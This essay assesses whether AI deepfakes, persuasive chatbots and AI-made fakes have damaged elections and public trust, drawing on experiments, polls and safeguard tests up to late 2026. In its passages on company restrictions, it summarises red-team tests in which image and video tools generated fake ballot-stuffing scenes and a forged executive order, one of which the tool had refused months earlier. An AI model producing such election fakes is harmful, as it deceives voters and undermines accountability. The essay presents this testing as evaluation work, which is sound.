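Deepfakes can hurt a politician, but it is less clear that they do more harm than other fakes. Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of 278 Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. Those who saw it thought less of him, though not of his party. In an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger with about 5,700 Americans, a fake video of a scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren deceived roughly 42% of its viewers. Text and audio versions of the same false story deceived about the same share.

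Recognising a fake doesn't always remove its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. After a warning that this particular video was fake, some still relied on it when judging guilt, including people who believed the warning. The three experiments had fewer than 300 participants each, and the people in the videos were strangers to them. A fake would probably do less damage to the reputation of a well-known senator than to that of a county board candidate, whom most voters don't know.

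### From an experiment to an election

Experimenters pay participants for their attention, but in an election a voter has to come across the message and choose not to skip it, and may hear the other side's answer an hour later. Experimenters also tend to measure opinions soon after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues still found more than a third of the effect after a month, but the rest had faded. And a shift of a few points on a scale of support usually isn't enough to make a Trump voter vote for Harris.

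The effect of chatbots on an election depends on how many voters they reach. As a rough example, suppose that a state has 5 million voters, that 1% of them have a long political conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and that 3% of those people switch sides. Then 1,500 votes move and the margin changes by 3,000, or 0.06 points, which could decide only a very close race. Using experiments with 10,417 people and the real costs of reaching voters, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated more carefully that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods. But they found that campaigns could scale up the traditional methods much more easily.

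That limit may not last. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually phone voters to win them over. Voters also approach chatbots themselves, so nobody has to pay to reach them. According to Shuham, about 200 campaigns used a progressive group's tool in 2026 to monitor and improve chatbots' answers about their candidates. If many voters come to rely on chatbots to learn about officials, a systematic error or bias in the answers could distort accountability more than fake posts could. The published experiments also used models well behind those of late 2026, so their results may understate what chatbots can now do.

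Kreps and Kriner were right about AI's ability to persuade, although its advantage seems to come more from arguing with people at length than from good English or microtargeting. They were also right that political use would spread, but AI did not become common in American campaign advertising until 2026, and most of the money came from domestic groups. The evidence does not support their forecast of AI's effects. AI may have changed some votes, perhaps enough to matter in a close local race that nobody has studied, but no study has found that it led large numbers of voters to believe false things about officials and vote accordingly. There is no sign in elections through November 2026 that AI has stopped voters from holding officials to account.

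## Public trust and the proposed safeguards

Kreps and Kriner call trust the most important currency in a political system, and their argument about it would hold even if AI never changed a vote. The argument has four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. People see AI-made fakes, or hear about them, and lose confidence that they can tell what is real. Surveys that repeat the same question over several years could show this.
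2. They start to distrust genuine news as well. To test this, researchers would have to make a random group of people more aware of fakes and compare its trust in reliable news with that of a similar group.
3. Their distrust of the news spreads to government. Trust in government would have to fall because trust in news fell, and not because of a war or a recession.
4. They stop following politics or rely more on party loyalty. Interest in elections would fall, or the gap between the parties would widen.

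### Trust in news is about where it was before ChatGPT

In the 1970s, about 70% of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and accurately. By 2020 only 40% did, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* The figure was 34% in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gallup's readings since then have been 32%, 31%, 28% and, in September 2026, 33% (Scribner 2026, *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*). Trust therefore fell six points in the two years before ChatGPT and one point, well within the margin of error, in the four years after it. Most of the recent rebound came from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year (Fischer 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*).

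A differently worded question produced similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), 62% of adults had at least some trust in information from national news organizations, compared with 61% in August 2022. Trust in information from social media rose from 33% to 38% over the same period. If fakes were destroying trust, trust in social media should have fallen first, because people encounter most fakes there. More doubt about social media would be reasonable, so the rise is not entirely good news.

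The most direct measure of the first step comes from the polling centre AP-NORC (2026), which asked people whether it is easy to know if information is true. Only 37% said yes, but the figure had changed little since 2024. Many Americans were already unsure what to believe in 2024, and two years of rapidly improving fakes don't seem to have added much to their doubt.

Trust in government was also low long before generative AI. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that it fell from 73% of Americans in 1958 to about a quarter by 1980, after Vietnam, Watergate and a weak economy. It has not risen above 30% since 2007. It was 16% in June 2023, a few months before the essay appeared, and 17% in September 2025. The overall figure barely changed because two large shifts offset each other after Donald Trump returned to office. Democrats' trust fell from 25% to 9%, while Republicans'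 rose from 8% to 26%. Since the 1970s, Americans have trusted the government more when their own party held the White House.

Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, published in October, that Gallup's measures of trust in the federal government and in each of its three branches had fallen to record lows. Kreps and Kriner expected distrust of the media to lower trust in government, but trust in government fell while trust in the media rose. The fall also has more obvious explanations. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found growing unhappiness with the economy and the conflict with Iran, and 30% approval of the president.

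Low trust did not make people disengage from politics. Democrats had the least trust in government, but supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republican ones to be extremely motivated to vote. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in national news narrowed from 35 points in 2022 to 23 in 2026.

This doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since trust in news might have risen further without it. Pew's figure for national news rose from 59% to 67% and then fell to 56% between September 2024 and September 2025, so an effect of two or three points would be undetectable.

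### An experiment with newspaper readers

A field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ) avoids this problem by randomizing which readers learned about AI fakes. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, showed some readers three pairs of photographs and asked which image in each pair was AI-generated. Other readers saw similar photographs, all real, and had to say which country each came from. In total, 17,199 people took one of the two quizzes in February and March 2025.

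The AI quiz was meant to be humbling. Readers got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. Afterwards they were 0.3 standard deviations more worried about misinformation than the other group, and they trusted every news source on the list a little less, including SZ. In their latest analysis, from July 2026, Campante and colleagues put the average loss of trust at about 0.05 standard deviations, half the figure in their 2025 paper. That would change the result of a yes-or-no survey question by roughly two percentage points. SZ's trust score fell by only 0.02 from 2.91, on a scale with a maximum of 3.

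The same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and each outlet reports the truth with some error. AI adds an error of size ∆ at ordinary outlets, but only α∆, where α is between 0 and 1, at an outlet that is good at catching fakes. Trust in the careful outlet falls because it is less reliable than before, but demand for it can rise because it is now more reliable relative to its competitors. Kreps and Kriner overlooked this possibility. They treated believing nothing as the natural defence against fakes, but readers can also turn to an outlet that checks for them, which takes less effort than checking everything themselves.

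This only weakly supports the second step of their argument. The loss of trust was small and may not have lasted. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and smaller sample, found no significant effect on worry or trust. The extra visits also faded within a couple of weeks.

A bigger limitation is that about 94% of the participants subscribed to SZ, so they already had a newspaper they trusted, and the warning about fakes came from that newspaper. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' habits barely changed. Someone who gets news from short videos and trusts no newspaper might take the same quiz and conclude that everything is fake. The experiment also didn't measure views of government, so it can't show whether distrust spreads to government.

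### The liar's dividend

A politician can exploit doubt about what is real without making a fake. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane near Detroit. Thousands of people were there, and many of them filmed it, as did the press. In September 2025, he suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was AI-generated, although the White House had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance.

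Both claims were easy to disprove, and there is no good evidence on how many people believed them. The best evidence on whether such claims work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal and then read a response from the politician falsely calling the story misinformation. When the scandal was presented as text, this response won back some support, more than apologizing or staying silent did. It mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video, and it did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

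The liar's dividend is real, but it doesn't depend on AI, because politicians could already falsely call a written story fake. AI matters more for video, which was the one kind of evidence that politicians couldn't easily discredit with a false denial. Researchers should repeat the experiments, because they took place before convincing AI video was cheap and common, and video may now be less effective against false denials.

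Nate Persily of Stanford thinks people doubting real content is a bigger danger than people falling for fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. The article describes an ad by Ken Paxton in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks the real Talarico had made, with some of the wording changed. Kreps thought Paxton would have done better to present the quotes on their own. By having an artificial speaker deliver real statements, Paxton gave viewers a reason to doubt things his opponent had actually said.

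### Distrust of AI is not distrust of everything

In the same article, from September 2026, Kreps said that the one thing left and right seem to agree on is "that they don't trust AI". Kreps and Kriner had feared that people would believe nothing, or nobody outside their own party, and recommended that they "trust but verify". Distrust of AI is compatible with both attitudes, so it doesn't by itself show that the forecast is coming true. It matters more whether people reject fakes while still believing accurate reports.

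Becoming more suspicious in general doesn't make people better at telling real news from fake. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans and people from other countries rated real and AI-written fake news stories about South Africa. The people from other countries were more suspicious and gave lower ratings overall, so they were more accurate on the fake stories but less accurate on the true ones.

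So far Americans look more sceptical than nihilistic. They dislike AI-made content, but their trust in news organizations has held steady and remains well above their trust in social media. A lesson about fakes led SZ's readers to read a reliable newspaper more. Left and right also agree, which does not look like polarization.

Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is "tiring" and that people may end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. That is a good rule for an anonymous clip of ballot fraud but a bad one for footage of police misconduct filmed by a bystander with no established reputation. A well-known newspaper can withstand a general rise in suspicion much more easily than an unknown witness can.

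### Detection software

Kreps and Kriner's first remedy was software that detects AI-generated content. They reasoned that the neural networks behind generative AI contain information about what their output looks like, so the same kind of model could recognise it. They expected the software to vary in accuracy and to be a partial solution.

Early detectors of AI-written text performed poorly. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, three months before the essay appeared. That detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If an agency received 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them AI-written, it would flag 260 of the AI-written comments and 810 of the human ones, so about three quarters of the flagged comments would be human. Later detectors are far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector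 they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages.

Ordinary users still have poor tools for detecting fake images, audio and video. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting and democracy. Between February and August 2026, the team used AI tools to make fake election material and then asked popular chatbots whether it was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even when they had made the images themselves. The chatbots failed again when the team retested them after a California law began requiring AI companies to attach data about an image's origin and to offer the public free detection tools.

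This is strong evidence against the idea that a model can recognise its own work. It is weaker evidence against detection in general, because a specialised detector or a tool that reads a hidden mark in the file might have done better. But many people who see a suspicious picture will ask a chatbot, and a confident wrong answer leaves them worse off than no answer.

Even a perfect detector would not identify lies, since people write false stories without AI and honest letters with it.

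### Company restrictions and voluntary commitments

Kreps and Kriner also put some hope in the AI companies. They cited ChatGPT's refusal to explain how someone could misuse AI against nuclear command systems, and they welcomed the voluntary commitments seven companies had made to the Biden administration.

Restrictions on what chatbots write about elections now work quite well. The Brennan Center gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and noncitizen voting, using details from the profiles of real election deniers. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though some made small errors while rebutting them. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) similarly reports that no chatbot affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, although Gemini gave ambiguous or hedged answers to 18% of them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign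 propaganda* (2026), reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the false premise.

These results count against the essay's view that the public can't find out what is true, because a voter who doubts a rumour can now get a mostly accurate answer in seconds. But they don't show that voters who believe the rumour will check it.

Restrictions on images are much weaker. Every tool the Brennan Center tested for making images, audio or video produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box or a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools quietly left out the incriminating detail instead of refusing. Runway generated the scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Gemini then added the ballots when the team uploaded the picture and asked for them.

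Voluntary safeguards are hard to rely on because companies are free to change them. When the team retested in October, ChatGPT had improved and answered such requests with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. These changes came within about six months, in an election year. Company rules also don't restrict models that anyone can download and run without those rules.

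### Warning labels and digital literacy

Many states require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI, which should help viewers know what to doubt. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested these disclaimers on ads for an invented mayoral candidate. It made one ad without AI and another with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate, then showed each with and without a disclaimer. Approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Many viewers didn't notice the disclaimer when it was in small type.

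The consultants' association has an interest in this result, because its members make the ads and would prefer fewer rules. The result is also less damning than it sounds, because viewers of the ad made without AI saw a false warning and reasonably became suspicious. The main problem is that the same generic sentence covers everything from a touched-up background to a forged speech. A campaign loses trust if it admits a trivial use of AI, but not if it hides a forgery and nobody catches it.

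The last remedy Kreps and Kriner proposed was digital literacy, including learning to recognise AI's formulaic writing. They compared this writing to the five-paragraph essay and thought anyone who used ChatGPT somewhat regularly would find it predictable. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found good support for this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. Five frequent users judged 300 articles, and their majority vote misclassified only one. People who rarely used such tools did little better than chance.

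Most readers don't seem to use this skill when they read the news. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted AI-written fake news as much as fake news by human writers, and they trusted AI-written anti-vaccine articles more than human-written ones. Familiarity with the subject didn't reliably help either. In the study of South African news, people who followed the country's news more often tended to make fewer mistakes about true stories but more about AI-written fake ones. Style is also a poor clue to truth, since honest publishers use AI too, and a propagandist can ask a model to write less formulaically.

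Checking a claim against other sources is better advice because it works whoever wrote the claim. But literacy lessons can also make people doubt true information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false information, but also less likely to believe true information. A campaign that only teaches people to spot fakes could therefore produce the distrust that worried Kreps and Kriner, so it should also teach them which sources to believe.

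Kreps and Kriner were right that most people can't reliably tell AI-made content from the real thing. Chatbots are little help in identifying AI-made images. Fakes are common, and Trump has dismissed genuine footage as AI. But the essay's firmest prediction, that these tools "will erode" trust in the media, has not come true in national surveys. The best experiment found a small loss of trust that may have faded within a year, and nobody has shown that AI-made content reduces trust in government. Of the safeguards, chatbots' refusal to endorse false election claims has the strongest evidence, although no one has measured whether it makes voters better informed.
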